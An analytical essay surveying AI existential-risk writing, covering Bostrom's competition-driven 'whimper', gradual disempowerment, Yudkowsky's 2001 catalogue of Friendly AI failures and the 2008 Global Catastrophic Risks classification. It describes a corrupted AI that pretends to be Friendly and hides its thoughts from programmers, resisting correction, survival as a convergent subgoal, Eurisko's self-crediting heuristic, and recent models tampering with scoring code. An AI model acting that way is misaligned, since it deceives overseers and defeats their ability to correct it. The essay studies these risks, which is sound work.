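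These replies are stronger against the claim that play would survive than against the claim that consciousness would. Consciousness might survive because certain kinds of thinking are impossible without it, and then no auditor could replace it. Bostrom doesn't rule this out. He aims to undermine confidence that evolution leads to good outcomes, so he only has to show that we don't know what future competition will reward.

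Another objection is that modern life has become more comfortable and leisurely despite competition. Bostrom thinks this may be temporary. The economy has grown faster than the population for two centuries because few people try to have as many children as possible and human babies take a long time to grow up. But Hutterite women, whose Anabaptist community opposes birth control, already have nine children on average. Fast copying of uploads would remove the biological limit on population growth, and average income could fall back towards subsistence.

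Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, adds a historical example. Early farmers were less well nourished and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land. Farmers tended to win fights over territory, and over thousands of years nearly everybody became a farmer, although most people would probably not have chosen it. Competition can evidently impose a worse way of life on almost the whole species. The example gives less support to the idea that such a change would be permanent, since industry later transformed farming societies. Assadi suggests that rapid technological change now prevents any one set of practices from taking over completely, and that this protection might end if progress slowed.

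### Property, distance and alliances

If property rights hold, hobbyists can go on living as they like on what they own. Hanson argued in 1994 that these rights might well hold. He gave the example of short people, who could in theory kill all the tall people but don't, because they have tall friends and because another group might be next. He recommended that uploads live among ordinary people and share their banks and laws, since violence is more common between groups that live apart.

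Bostrom doubts that markets and property law would be enough to preserve hobbyists, for three reasons. First, powerful non-hobbyists could rob hobbyists, openly or by getting governments to pass unfair laws, and nobody yet owns most of space. Second, hobbyists might change their minds over time or have offspring who don't share their tastes. Third, everybody might want hobbyists to exist in the distant future but leave others to pay for them.

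Enforcement would be especially hard in space. In March 1998 Wei Dai, whom both Hanson and Bostrom thank for comments, suggested that colonists could police their neighbours. Hanson (1998), in the e-mail *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, answered that the resources needed to catch anyone who got ahead would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Dai then asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions and leave the interiors largely alone. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to find out. Hanson's colonists travel short distances, so selection acts over many generations. *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, instead assumes that colonists travel very far in a few long jumps. Selection then has only a few generations to act, and competition might lead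 to different strategies.

Bostrom also qualifies his own argument about insecure property. If a war over resources broke out, hobbyists would not necessarily all be on one side. Each coalition would want allies, and advanced minds might be able to bind themselves permanently to a coalition and prove it. Hobbyists who joined the winners could then be permanently safe. Among plants or animals, one would expect the less efficient type to go extinct, but this doesn't automatically follow among agents who can make binding agreements. The war would still be wasteful and dangerous, and the winning coalition would in effect be a singleton, which Bostrom would prefer to create without a war.

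### The singleton as a remedy

The first of a singleton's two possible methods would be to prevent dangerous competitors from appearing, but Bostrom thinks this would fail. Error-correcting codes could stop accidental changes when a mind is copied, but minds also change when they learn, enhance themselves and exchange modules. Some people alive today would happily give up leisure or outsource their thinking to get ahead, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

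The better method is to change incentives. The singleton could tax outsourcing and subsidise conscious minds with interests of their own, and people would still outsource the tasks where this brought the greatest return. It wouldn't have to eliminate every other kind of agent. Robots without feelings might own property and still benefit everyone else if they created more resources than they took.

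A local government that tried this would fall behind its rivals, as the taxed country does in the example. If its leaders foresaw that outcome, the threat of competition alone could lead them to abandon their subsidies before any rival overtook them.

The singleton could be worse than the whimper it is meant to prevent. Bostrom acknowledges that it could increase the risk of a permanent, global and oppressive regime, and he treats what to promote now as a separate question. A remedy for the whimper could therefore make the world-government entries among his own crunches and shrieks more likely, and he does not estimate whether that added risk would outweigh the reduced risk of the whimper.

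Assadi questions whether only a singleton would work. Strong cooperation between independent powers might be enough, as it was for the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s assigned fishing spots by lot, rotated them daily and enforced the rules themselves. The disagreement is partly about words, because Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to include a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a moral code that everyone shares and that provides for its own enforcement.

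Assadi's other alternative, a strong advantage for defence, is more clearly distinct from a singleton. A community that nobody can conquer can ignore its competitors and keep its hobbies. Defence protects it from extinction, but it would still become a marginal share of the total if others claimed the rest of space.

Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could choose its own future without a world government, strong cooperation or a defensive advantage. One can therefore estimate the minimum chance that competition will decide the future as the chance that all three fail to appear. This is the product of each one's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each of these chances were 40%, another invented figure, the result would be 0.4³, or 6.4%. Assadi doesn't defend any particular number and leaves open how bad such a future would be. He also warns that attempts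 to prevent it might fail or create serious risks of their own.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a similar danger that does not involve uploads or space travel. They argue that even incremental progress in AI could cause an existential catastrophe by eroding human influence over the systems society depends on. Existing trends and incentives could bring this about without an openly hostile AI or any single breakthrough. As in Bostrom's whimper, no one has to intend the result, and individuals cannot prevent it just by behaving well.

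Bostrom would not necessarily regret a world of happy, conscious machines in which humans no longer mattered, but Kulveit and colleagues have reason to regard that world as a failure, because they want human values and preferences to keep guiding society. The danger they describe is also closer, since it can begin in a society of ordinary humans. Like Kasirzadeh's imagined collapse, it would not count as a whimper if it came before posthumanity. Kulveit and colleagues propose more research and data, regulation, international coordination and major changes to society, all of which governments could begin without first forming a singleton.

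A later critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), argues that gradual scenarios, including this one, assume, openly or not, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. Bostrom's argument has a comparable weakness, because a small competitive advantage matters only if the same kind of competition lasts long enough. In the example with two growth rates, the other type could win if a war or a new technology changed which type grew faster at any time in those 503 periods.

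## The failures of Friendliness listed in the 2001 design document

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* describes ways an AI designed to benefit people might end up harming them. In these cases the machine doesn't work as its makers intended, whereas Bostrom's evolutionary whimper could happen even if every machine did. Yudkowsky thought most of these failures unlikely, largely because of how he expected the AI to choose its actions.

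### How the AI chooses

The AI in the document has a model of the world as it is and a description of the world it wants. It predicts the result of each action it considers, then takes the action whose result best fulfils its supergoals. Its actions therefore depend on its beliefs as well as its goals. For example, a mind that wants a wet sponge but believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire.

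Subgoals only save computing time. An AI can't work out how each small movement will affect all of humanity, so it works towards an intermediate step instead. With enough computing power, it could predict the effect of every action on its supergoals directly and would not need subgoals. Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue counted pieces to judge a position, but pieces have no value in chess except as a means of winning.

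A subgoal gets all its value from its parent goal, so the AI has no reason to promote or protect it for its own sake. People most often asked Yudkowsky whether subgoals might override the supergoals. For instance, an AI might be curious because curiosity makes it better at helping people, and later sacrifice people to satisfy its curiosity. He answers that the AI compares actions only by how well they fulfil its supergoals, so it would have no inclination to do this. If it did so anyway, its code would have a bug, and the AI could recognise it as one.

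Another worry is that an AI might turn a useful subgoal into a permanent instinct because instincts are quicker. Humans retaliate by instinct, partly because our brains are too slow to work out each time whether retaliation would benefit us. Yudkowsky guesses that an instinct would make an AI between 0.01% and 1% faster at retaliating. But the AI would then sometimes retaliate when this damaged its supergoals, so an AI that cared about those supergoals would not adopt the instinct.

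Yudkowsky thinks no built-in restriction can hold the AI for long, because it can rewrite any part of its own code. It should stay Friendly because it judges any change to its goals by the goals it has now. He gives the example of Gandhi, who could have chosen to be evil but cared about the people who would have suffered.

### Ordinary and catastrophic failures

An ordinary failure of Friendliness is a harmful mistake by an AI that still has the goal of being Friendly. A failure is catastrophic when the AI loses that goal because the error has wiped out, disabled or bypassed whatever would have corrected it.

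"Catastrophic" here describes the damage to the AI's goals, not the number of victims. If an AI drops a refrigerator out of a window without checking the pavement and kills a passer-by, that is an ordinary failure, and the AI will try to make sure it never happens again. An error that deletes the AI's concern for people overnight is catastrophic even if nobody has been harmed yet.

An ordinary failure could also kill everyone if the AI was powerful enough when it made its mistake, even though the AI would still be Friendly and would presumably regret what it had done. Either kind of failure can therefore cause what Bostrom calls a bang. Yudkowsky's distinction is useful to a programmer, who needs to know whether the AI will help repair the fault or resist the repair.

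### Autonomic blindness

To avoid dropping the refrigerator on somebody, the AI has to know that heavy objects fall and that falling objects injure people. It also needs enough computing power to work out the consequences, and must realise that this action needs more checking than opening a bottle of Coke. Yudkowsky calls the range of consequences that an AI examines its "predictive horizon". People seem to know at once which actions need a wide horizon. An AI might not, because the one he imagines runs on 32 fast processors that are poor at recognising patterns, whereas a brain has about 100 trillion slow connections that are good at it.

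He proposes checking in layers. While making a plan, the AI uses quick rules that look only at nearby effects. Once the plan is complete, the AI checks whether it might have large, irreversible consequences and, if so, whether they are bad. Running this check once on the finished plan takes much less computation than running it on every alternative along the way.

Autonomic blindness occurs when a harmful action is divided too finely for the AI's checks to catch it. An AI that would notice a decision to clear a large part of its memory might not notice a million tiny decisions that each cleared 64 kilobytes, although together they would erase 64 gigabytes. Humans hardly ever have this problem because they can't take a thousand actions at once. Yudkowsky says the nearest human equivalent is an epileptic fit.

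The best defence against autonomic blindness would be an AI that understood itself well enough to be aware of everything large that it did. Until then, programmers could sample its small decisions at random and look for suspicious patterns, or route every action in the outside world through a single point for inspection. Yudkowsky expected that no AI capable of harming even one person would have this problem, but he called this a personal estimate and said that a cautious designer shouldn't rely on it.

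### Non-malicious mistakes

A non-malicious mistake is a failure by the AI to achieve its own goals, perhaps because it has a fact wrong or hasn't looked far enough ahead. Yudkowsky compares it to putting on your shoes before your socks. He finds such mistakes the least frightening on his list, since the AI regrets the result as much as anyone. He calls each one "literally anti-catastrophic" because the AI will trace the cause and change itself to prevent similar mistakes.

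Humans take risks partly because their competitors do, but an AI that isn't yet intelligent enough to act safely could also put off a dangerous action for hours or years, until its software or hardware improved. This is less reassuring if the AI's owners have competitors and won't let it wait.

He relied on two further reasons for optimism throughout the list. Mistakes should become rarer as an AI becomes more intelligent, and harmless mistakes should appear long before dangerous ones.

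### The Riemann Hypothesis catastrophe

In a "subgoal stomp", an AI pursues a subgoal in a way that ruins the supergoal it was meant to serve. In Yudkowsky's main example, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis. The AI needs computing power, so it turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", his word for matter rearranged into the most efficient possible computer. This kills everyone, including the person who asked for the proof. Yudkowsky traces this outcome to two quite different causes.

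One failure is a predictive horizon that is too short. The AI cares about people and works on the hypothesis only to fulfil their requests, but it starts converting the solar system without working out what will happen to them, or without knowing enough to see that they would mind. This is a non-malicious mistake on a huge scale. Even a crude rule, such as adding up how many grams of matter a plan affects, would prompt the AI to think harder before going ahead. He also argues that an AI able to rebuild the solar system would be clever enough to notice that this kills people, and that its programmers would already have seen many smaller mistakes of the same kind in the laboratory.

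The other possible cause is that the programmers make solving the hypothesis a supergoal, perhaps the only one. The AI then makes no mistake by its own standards. The programmers themselves see the proof as a subgoal, since they want somebody to be able to read it and wouldn't kill six billion people to get it. But they give the AI the goal without their reasons for it. Yudkowsky says this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity" and complete recklessness.

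He admits, however, that subtler versions of the same idea were among the most common suggestions from people who worried about controlling AI. They thought an order would be safer if the AI had to obey it unconditionally. An unconditional promise has more force for a human, who might otherwise look for an excuse to break it. He argues that removing the conditions adds no force in an AI and only makes the order less sensitive to circumstances. He wants programmers to explain their reasons to the AI, so that it can tell when an order no longer serves its purpose.

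Dividing failures by cause separates two cases that would look the same to the victims but need different remedies. More intelligence would help an AI with a short predictive horizon, but it would only make an AI with the wrong supergoal better at converting the solar system. Bostrom's version involves only the wrong supergoal.

Yudkowsky treats the Devil's contract as a related failure, in which an AI obeys the words of an order but misses the intention behind them. In the "diabolic" version, the servant resents its orders and chooses the worst reading, so that somebody who wishes for youth becomes a baby. In the "golemic" version, the servant doesn't understand the order, and polishes the dishes until they are as thin as paper. He thought people brought up the Devil's contract far more often than its likelihood and seriousness justified.

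### Convergent subgoals

The AI in the example converts the solar system to get a proof, but an AI with some other goal might do the same. Yudkowsky calls a subgoal "convergent" if it would help with many different supergoals. Becoming more effective is the most obvious case, and more computing power or physical capability helps with nearly everything. An AI already 99.9% sure of its proof could still gain a little certainty by checking it on a larger computer. Even a tiny gain is a reason to convert the solar system, unless the AI's goals give value to the solar system as it is.

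Survival is also a convergent subgoal, even for an AI with no attachment to itself. The AI aims for a future that contains a capable agent with the same goals, and staying alive is a simple way to ensure this. An agent with those goals that had just arrived from the star Aldebaran would do just as well. One exception is an AI whose only goal is to do something once, irreversibly. It has no reason to survive afterwards, and might then stop, fix on a leftover subgoal or act at random.

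Yudkowsky didn't regard any of this as a "killer problem". A subgoal has no special power over a particular AI just because most AIs would share it. An AI that values people's lives and wishes will calculate that turning their bodies into computers is undesirable, however useful the computers might be. He also saw some advantages. Programmers wouldn't need to install curiosity or a wish to improve, because a Friendly AI would develop both as ways of helping people. They could also work out which harmful actions a young AI was likely to find attractive, and warn it against them before it could foresee the harm itself.

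He did see one convergent subgoal as a threat to his design. Most agents want to keep their present supergoals, because an agent whose supergoals changed would stop pursuing the present ones. An AI that defended its supergoals for this reason would resist correction. He proposed that the AI treat its supergoals as uncertain estimates of what Friendliness really is, and what the programmers say as evidence about it. The AI would then put getting its goals right ahead of keeping them unchanged.

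The argument covers only an AI that keeps its concern for people. Once a catastrophic failure removes that concern, convergent subgoals make almost any remaining goal dangerous. Yudkowsky calls the conversion of matter the main reason to ensure that the first superintelligence is Friendly. Very different design faults could therefore have the same result for humanity.

### Habituation

An AI that does something often enough might keep doing it out of habit when it no longer makes sense. Most people who raised this with Yudkowsky imagined the AI forming a habit of surviving or gathering power. He suspected that they were thinking of human weaknesses, so he invented a mistake that no human would make. For eight weeks, a programmer regularly asks the AI for the time, always between 6:22 and 6:53 in the evening. When the programmer then asks at 7:13, the AI answers "Six-thirteen PM" because it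 has learned always to begin with "six".

An AI would regard such a habit as a defect, since it leads to wrong answers, and would try to prevent it. It could record which subgoal each shortcut came from and drop the shortcut when the subgoal lapsed. It could also predict where habits would be risky and think those decisions through every time. Yudkowsky expected habituation to cause little trouble in any AI clever enough to threaten humanity, except when the AI modified its own goal system, where falling into habits could be catastrophic. He wanted the AI to make those decisions consciously and with a very wide predictive horizon.

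### Wireheading and Eurisko

A "wireheaded" AI values a sign of success in its own mind more than the success itself. The document discusses this failure twice, as "Wireheading 1" and "Wireheading 2".

"Wireheading 1" responds to the claim that any AI must end up wireheading. On this view, whatever part of a mind registers success becomes its real goal. An AI that counts the goals it has achieved would eventually care only about the count, and would use up whole solar systems to store larger and larger numbers.

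Yudkowsky replies that an AI can notice success by an ordinary thought and doesn't need a separate pleasure mechanism. He also argues that if a counter that signals success can replace the goal, then the AI's belief about the counter should replace the counter, and the AI could believe that the number was enormous without storing it. His most important answer is that the AI judges each possible future by its present supergoals, so it thinks "Uh oh" when it pictures itself broken and blissful while nobody receives any help.

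The last answer works for an AI whose goals refer to things in the outside world, but not for one that its programmers built to maximise the counter, because a future with a huge number in it meets that AI's goal. The argument about beliefs is even weaker, since it shows only that wireheading would be strange behaviour, not that it couldn't happen.

"Wireheading 2" opens with a precedent, quoted at length from a 1983 article by Douglas Lenat about Eurisko, his program for discovering new heuristics (rules of thumb). Eurisko's heuristics were pieces of code that could alter other heuristics, and the program gave each one a score for its worth. One of the first it produced, h59, soon had a score close to the maximum of 999. Lenat and his colleagues couldn't at first see why h59 was so valuable, but then found that whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture, h59 added its own name to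 the list of discoverers.

Another heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and that the program should delete them. By luck, this heuristic was among the first that Eurisko deleted, which ended the problem. To prevent behavior like h59's, Lenat eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the program couldn't change it.

Yudkowsky called the corruption of a program's goals "literally the oldest problem in Friendly AI". He thought that sealing off the goal system would probably work for any young AI, as it had for Eurisko, but not for long. He wanted the AI itself to accept a ban on changing its goal system because its programmers had told it that such changes would probably do harm. As it became better at predicting the effects of a particular change, it could relax the ban.

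He also explains why a mature AI wouldn't copy h59. Suppose a subgoal has a 90% chance of leading to its parent goal. If the AI changed the stored figure to 100%, it would spend more resources on that subgoal without making it any more likely to work, and its other plans would suffer. An AI that looks far enough ahead will see this and leave the figure alone.

That defence needs a mind that compares a change with the purpose of the whole system. Nothing in Eurisko made that comparison when h59 appeared. The heuristic succeeded because the scoring rule rewarded what it did, not because it wanted a high score.

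### Blind evolution

Researchers who build an AI by evolution face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Yudkowsky imagines them copying an AI many times, making random changes to the copies, testing each one at chess and keeping the winners. The test measures only chess, so any other quality can disappear, including concern for people. Even if the first AI played chess only in order to reproduce, its descendants would end up wanting just to win. They might develop an instinct to protect their pawns but none to protect their own memory, because only losing a game threatens them.

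He thought this method might produce a superintelligence with enough computing power, perhaps 10^25 operations a second, but that it probably wouldn't be Friendly. He would try it only as a last resort, for instance if self-copying nanorobots were already consuming the Earth.

A careful project might reduce the danger by starting with a Friendly AI that helped to check each change. Yudkowsky suggested a quick screen, which would use a tenth of the available computing power and should be enough by itself, followed by a full screen that would use all of it. If the full screen ever caught a harmful change that the quick one had missed, the researchers should treat this as a mock catastrophe and abandon the method. For each harmful change that got past both screens, he expected about a thousand to get past only the quick one. He still considered directed evolution substantially less safe than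 an AI that improves itself deliberately, and he knew of no way to make undirected evolution acceptably safe.

His main defence was to avoid evolution entirely, and the Singularity Institute had no plans to use it. But evolutionary methods were popular among academics, and he feared that their projects might have ten times as much money and hardware as anyone else. He thought that might let them succeed first even if other researchers were more capable.

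### The Nightmare Scenario

Yudkowsky reversed his reasons for optimism to find the worst case, which he called the "Nightmare Scenario". In it, a young AI that can modify itself makes an innocent error that destroys its whole goal system, and the programmers don't notice. The AI isn't yet intelligent enough to find such errors by searching its own code and past actions, but it is intelligent enough to hide the problem.

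From then on, the AI and its programmers want different things. If it can reason about other minds, it will probably realise that its best plan is to pretend to be Friendly until it becomes superintelligent. It might instead offer a bargain, such as agreeing to sit harmlessly on a disk until it can receive the rights of a citizen, but a designer can't count on that.

Programmers could reduce the danger by making the goal system less vulnerable to a single error, improving their methods of detecting errors, and teaching the AI at an earlier stage to check its own code. Yudkowsky would also give a young AI a rule never to hide its actions or thoughts from the programmers. If the AI expects them to panic and rewrite it on learning its thoughts, their panic is probably justified. An AI that has already stopped being Friendly would have no reason to follow the rule. The rule is useful mainly while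 the AI is still Friendly, because the AI can then help the programmers guard against what it might later become.

He also describes a "flight recorder", which would log every input to the AI, with exact times, in a form that nobody could alter. If the hardware always responded the same way to the same inputs, the programmers could reconstruct the AI's mind at any moment in its past. A deceptive AI must at some point think of hiding its intentions, perhaps for only an instant, and without a recorder somebody would have to notice that thought before the AI disguised it. The recorder would let the programmers search for the thought for years afterwards with better and better tools, and the AI would have to hide it from all of them.

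Replaying the AI's entire history would take as much computing as the AI had already used, and the programmers would have to build their tools without the AI's help, in case it had tampered with them. Yudkowsky doubted that the institute could afford a flight recorder at the start. Weekly copies of the AI would be cheaper but might miss the crucial moment.

### Whether mistakes become rarer and give warning

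The claim that mistakes become rarer with intelligence is plausible for errors of foresight, because a more intelligent AI will know more about falling refrigerators and what people need to stay alive. But the claim doesn't apply to an AI with the wrong supergoal, which can cause a disaster without any error of reasoning. Yudkowsky relied on the programmers' good sense to prevent this, and their judgment doesn't improve as the AI becomes more intelligent.

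He expected less serious errors to give early warning of worse ones. He predicted a hundred innocent mistakes before one that made the AI act in an unFriendly way, several dozen complete crashes before a catastrophic failure of Friendliness, and several dozen obvious catastrophic failures before one that nobody noticed. He concluded that programmers who had never seen a mistake cause a catastrophic failure could be fairly confident that none had occurred, though they still couldn't relax.

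If "several dozen" means 40, the chance that the first catastrophic failure goes unnoticed is 1 in 41, or about 2.4%. This assumes that the AI's ability to hide a failure stays the same. If it becomes able to hide half of its failures, the chance rises to 50%, and the programmers' records will look just as clean as before. Early experience with an AI that can't deceive anyone is therefore weak evidence about a later version that can.

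The warnings also take time to appear, and elsewhere in the document Yudkowsky tells designers not to count on having that time. They should plan for a hard takeoff and for an AI that would probably succeed if it tried to hide its thoughts. They should also tolerate no unrecoverable errors in the first version to surpass humans. An AI that developed so quickly might pass from harmless mistakes to dangerous ones before anybody had studied the harmless ones. Yudkowsky consistently kept his optimistic estimates separate from his design rules, but the estimates offer little comfort if an AI develops that quickly, which he thought was the most likely case.

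Reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure, still appeared in the far more capable models of 2025 and 2026. In tests, some tampered with the code that scored their work.

Harmless cases came first, as Yudkowsky predicted, since h59 hurt nobody in 1983. But the problem persisted despite that early warning and the greater ability of later systems. Those systems don't have the goal system he described, so their reward hacking doesn't refute his argument about his own design. It does show that his reassurance can't be assumed to apply to an AI built differently.

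Yudkowsky soon lost confidence in his approach. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalls realising in late 2002 what his 1997 AI proposals would have done. Even after he had recognised the need for Friendly AI, he writes, he "didn't emotionally believe in the possibility of failure". He had claimed to allow for a fundamental mistake, but then found arguments for going ahead without complete knowledge. He now thought he should have refused to proceed until he knew it was safe.

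In the e-mail *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) asked people to replace any links to *Creating Friendly AI*, the 2001 design document, with links to a draft of his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He called the draft the "new standard introductory material on Friendly AI". The chapter divides failures into technical and philosophical ones.

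## Sorting AI by cause in the 2008 Oxford volume and the lists before it

In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic follow eight chapters of background with thirteen on particular dangers, which they sort by origin. Yudkowsky's chapter is in the part called "Risks from Unintended Consequences".

| Class | Chapters |
|---|---|
| Risks from nature | Super-volcanoes; comets and asteroids; supernovae, gamma-ray bursts, solar flares and cosmic rays |
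| Risks from unintended consequences | Climate change; plagues and pandemics; artificial intelligence; physics experiments; social collapse |
| Risks from hostile acts | Nuclear war; nuclear terrorism; biotechnology; nanotechnology; totalitarianism |

The AI chapter takes up 38 pages, and of the thirteen chapters only the one on nuclear terrorism is longer. The editors warn against treating length as a measure of importance, since they sometimes gave a whole chapter to a risk that turned out to be small.

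### Where the rule bends

The scheme sorts events by whether they would happen without people and, if people cause them, whether those people mean to do harm. An asteroid strike comes from nature, a warmer climate is a side effect of burning fuel, and a terrorist's bomb is a hostile act.

The editors give their own counterexamples. An earthquake would happen without us, but it does little harm to people who live in tents or far from fault lines. The damage from a nuclear bomb depends partly on wind and rain. Famine once came mainly from drought or a shortage of prey, but now comes more often from wars, market failures and social breakdown, so its category has changed over time.

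Some subjects also fit two classes. Most germs arise in nature, but the editors put pandemics under unintended consequences because travel and trade spread them. The chapter on biotechnology, which includes germs made as weapons, is under hostile acts. The only chapter on nanotechnology, by Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, is also under hostile acts, although it covers accidents too. Somebody might release a weapon by mistake, or tiny robots might copy themselves until they had consumed the biosphere. The chapter on nuclear war likewise covers a war that nobody meant to start. In January 1995, Russian officials mistook a Norwegian weather rocket for a missile from an American submarine, and Boris Yeltsin had a few minutes to decide whether to launch.

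Advanced nanotechnology and superintelligence were both hypothetical in 2008, and either might do harm by accident or by intent. The editors put nanotechnology among the weapons and superintelligence among the accidents without explaining why. They were probably following their contributors. Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with machines that don't do what their makers want, whereas Phoenix and Treder feared that many individuals, companies and nations would gain the power to destroy all unprotected humans.

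### What the editors wrote about AI

The editors' introduction has about a page on AI. They don't consider AI an ongoing or imminent risk, and they concede that its seriousness is more controversial than that of pandemics. But they think that in the long run, AI more capable than the human brain may be one of the main challenges to humanity's future, and arguably the main one. They also hope that a friendly superintelligence could remove many of the other dangers in the book.

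They separate the date of the change from its speed. Someone could expect computers to take a very long time to match an average person's reasoning, but to become radically superhuman soon afterwards. So evidence that AI is far off is not evidence that it will arrive gradually.

The editors also treat AI as an exception to the argument of Hanson's chapter on social collapse. Hanson compares a catastrophe to a slip on the stairs, which may take you down only one step but can lead to more slips until you break your neck. Wars, plagues and storms vary in size, and much of the danger is that society may collapse afterwards. The editors think that with superintelligence as Yudkowsky imagined it, and with accidents in particle accelerators, we may be "either completely safe or altogether doomed".

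That is reasonable if a superintelligence appears suddenly and is much stronger than everyone else. A slower course, such as Kasirzadeh's imagined collapse of 2040, would be more like the fall downstairs. The introduction does not allow for this kind of AI disaster, although the chapters on AI and social collapse are in the same part of the book.

Hanson's proposed safeguard also works better against dangers other than AI. He suggests keeping a refuge, perhaps in a deep mineshaft, with enough people and supplies to repopulate the world. This might let humanity survive some disasters that would otherwise cause extinction, but it would be little use against a machine that was converting the whole planet into computing hardware.

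### What follows from calling it an accident

If nobody intends the harm, there is no enemy to deter, and the natural remedy is to build a better machine. The editors report Yudkowsky's conclusion that people must learn how to make a superintelligence Friendly before they learn how to make one at all. For hostile acts, the editors describe quite different remedies, including a stronger nuclear non-proliferation treaty, better control of the material for bombs, automatic checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and limits on how many actors possess the most destructive nanotechnology.

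Climate change is also an unintended consequence, but better engineering is only part of the remedy. In his foreword to the volume, the astronomer Martin Rees points out that carbon dioxide from Britain affects Australia as much as it affects Britain, so a solution requires coordinated action by all major nations.

A race to build AI could create the same kind of problem. Suppose two governments both know how to make a superintelligence safe, but the necessary tests take a year. Each fears that the other will finish first if it waits. One skips the tests, and its machine kills everyone. The governments had no agreement to wait. The category "unintended consequences" is correct because nobody intended this, but people can't tell from it whether to look for a technical remedy or a political one.

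The chapter on physics experiments is a closer comparison. In it, the physicist Frank Wilczek considers whether an accelerator might create a tiny black hole that swallows the Earth, start a reaction that converts ordinary matter into "strange" matter, or trigger a change in the vacuum that spreads at nearly the speed of light. He thinks all three are exceedingly unlikely. One of his reasons, which requires little theory, is that cosmic rays often have far more energy than the particles in any planned accelerator, and they have been striking the Earth and the moon for billions of years without causing such a disaster.

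There has been no comparable natural test of superintelligence, so its designers would have to rely on theory and on experience with weaker machines. Yudkowsky's worry about deception makes that experience less reassuring. Bostrom and Cirkovic also warn that the physicists best able to judge an experiment belong to a profession whose members want it to go ahead, a problem they say arises with many of the risks in the book. It applies to AI if the people best able to judge a machine are the ones building it.

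It is also unclear whose intentions count. A 2009 review of Bostrom and Cirkovic in the journal *Disaster Prevention and Management* lists "hostile artificial intelligence run amok" among the hazards. "Hostile" suggests the editors' class of hostile acts, while "run amok" suggests unintended consequences. A superintelligence that kills people because they are in its way does so on purpose, even if it bears them no malice and its makers meant no harm. The editors class this as an unintended consequence only because they go by the makers' intentions and not the machine's.

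Cases in which the machine obeys its owners fit even less well. A terrorist might order it to design a plague, or a government might use it to conquer its neighbours. Both are hostile acts under the editors' rule. In 2002, Bostrom's list of shrieks had included a repressive regime that controls the first superintelligence, but the 2008 introduction does not mention this danger in its account of AI. It comes up much later in the book, in a note to the chapter on totalitarianism.

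### Caplan on totalitarian rule

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote that chapter, the last in the volume. He asks whether the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived by nature or by luck. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. The Soviet Union and Maoist China were secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and became less brutal only under later leaders who would no longer accept the consequences. Caplan concludes that such regimes were weak because they couldn't ensure that each new leader was a true believer, and because their officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

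A regime can deal with the second weakness by isolating itself, but it then falls behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it could stagnate in safety, and its leaders would have no example of a better way to live.

Technology might deal with the first weakness. Caplan suggests that brain scans could expose sceptics within the ruling party, that drugs or genetic engineering could make people docile, and that longer lives for leaders could make succession rare. He doubts that better surveillance of the public would make much difference, since these regimes were already stable while their leaders remained committed. If he is right, a government that used AI only to watch its citizens would still be vulnerable to doubters at the top.

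AI is missing from his list of technologies. A machine that enforced a founder's wishes indefinitely would solve the problem of succession more completely than any drug, if its goals never changed.

Caplan's note that mentions AI is about how a world government might arise. He cites a 2006 article in which Bostrom suggested that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could let one nation or bloc of nations subjugate the rest. Caplan finds this highly implausible because modern communications would prevent the leader from keeping its monopoly for long enough. His objection is strongest if progress takes years and rivals can copy it. In a hard takeoff that lasted only hours, rivals might not have time to catch up even if the technology leaked promptly.

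Caplan expects a world government to arise slowly and democratically, if at all. Countries might unite for trade, as in Europe, or to deal with problems too large for any one of them, and the resulting government might later decay into tyranny. He warns that exaggerated fear of other catastrophes could give countries an excuse to unite. A totalitarian state could arise this way without anyone wanting one, so it could count as an unintended consequence under the editors' rule. The editors presumably classed totalitarianism under "hostile acts" because of what such governments do once they exist.

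Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand or more. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25% if it falls to one. These figures imply that he gave a single world state a chance of at most about 20%. If *p* is that chance and the number otherwise does not fall, then 0.25*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*) = 0.05, which makes *p* about 0.197. If the number could also fall without reaching one, *p* would be lower.

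By comparison, cheap genetic screening for personality changes his estimate only to 3% if parents remain free to choose, or to 10% if governments regulate it extensively. World government matters more to his estimate than this technology does, so an AI that made world conquest possible would affect the main variable, even though he discusses AI only to dismiss it. He admits that the numbers involve guesswork but defends them as a way to make disagreements clearer.

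### Leslie and deliberate replacement

In their acknowledgements, Bostrom and Cirkovic thank the philosopher John Leslie for stimulating their interest in extreme risks "many years ago". Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) groups the dangers loosely by subject. The first chapter is on war, pollution and disease, and the second is titled "Other Dangers". AI does not appear in any chapter title.

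Three years later, the abstract of *Risking human extinction* (Leslie, 1999) gave AI one item in a list of about ten. After disasters from nanotechnology, it lists "computers replacing humans entirely, as some people think would be desirable". Here humanity disappears because some people think its replacement would be an improvement, not because a machine misunderstands its orders or is captured by an enemy.

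Times Higher Education's *The end is nigh* describes the same attitude in more detail. It reports that several people working on AI had suggested computers might be happier, longer-lived and smarter than humans, so it could be good if they replaced all of us. At least one expert had announced that he was working towards this. The article objects that even very clever computers might not be conscious, in which case their lives would not be worth living.

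Deliberate replacement has no obvious place in the 2008 scheme. It is neither a natural risk nor an unintended consequence, and it is hardly a hostile act if the people who planned it were concerned for the welfare of future minds, although people who wanted to live might call it hostile. The scheme assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as harm. Leslie's list is broader. He includes the arguments of philosophers who see no duty to keep the human race in existence, so on his view a mistaken belief about ethics can be a cause of extinction.

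### Joy and self-replication

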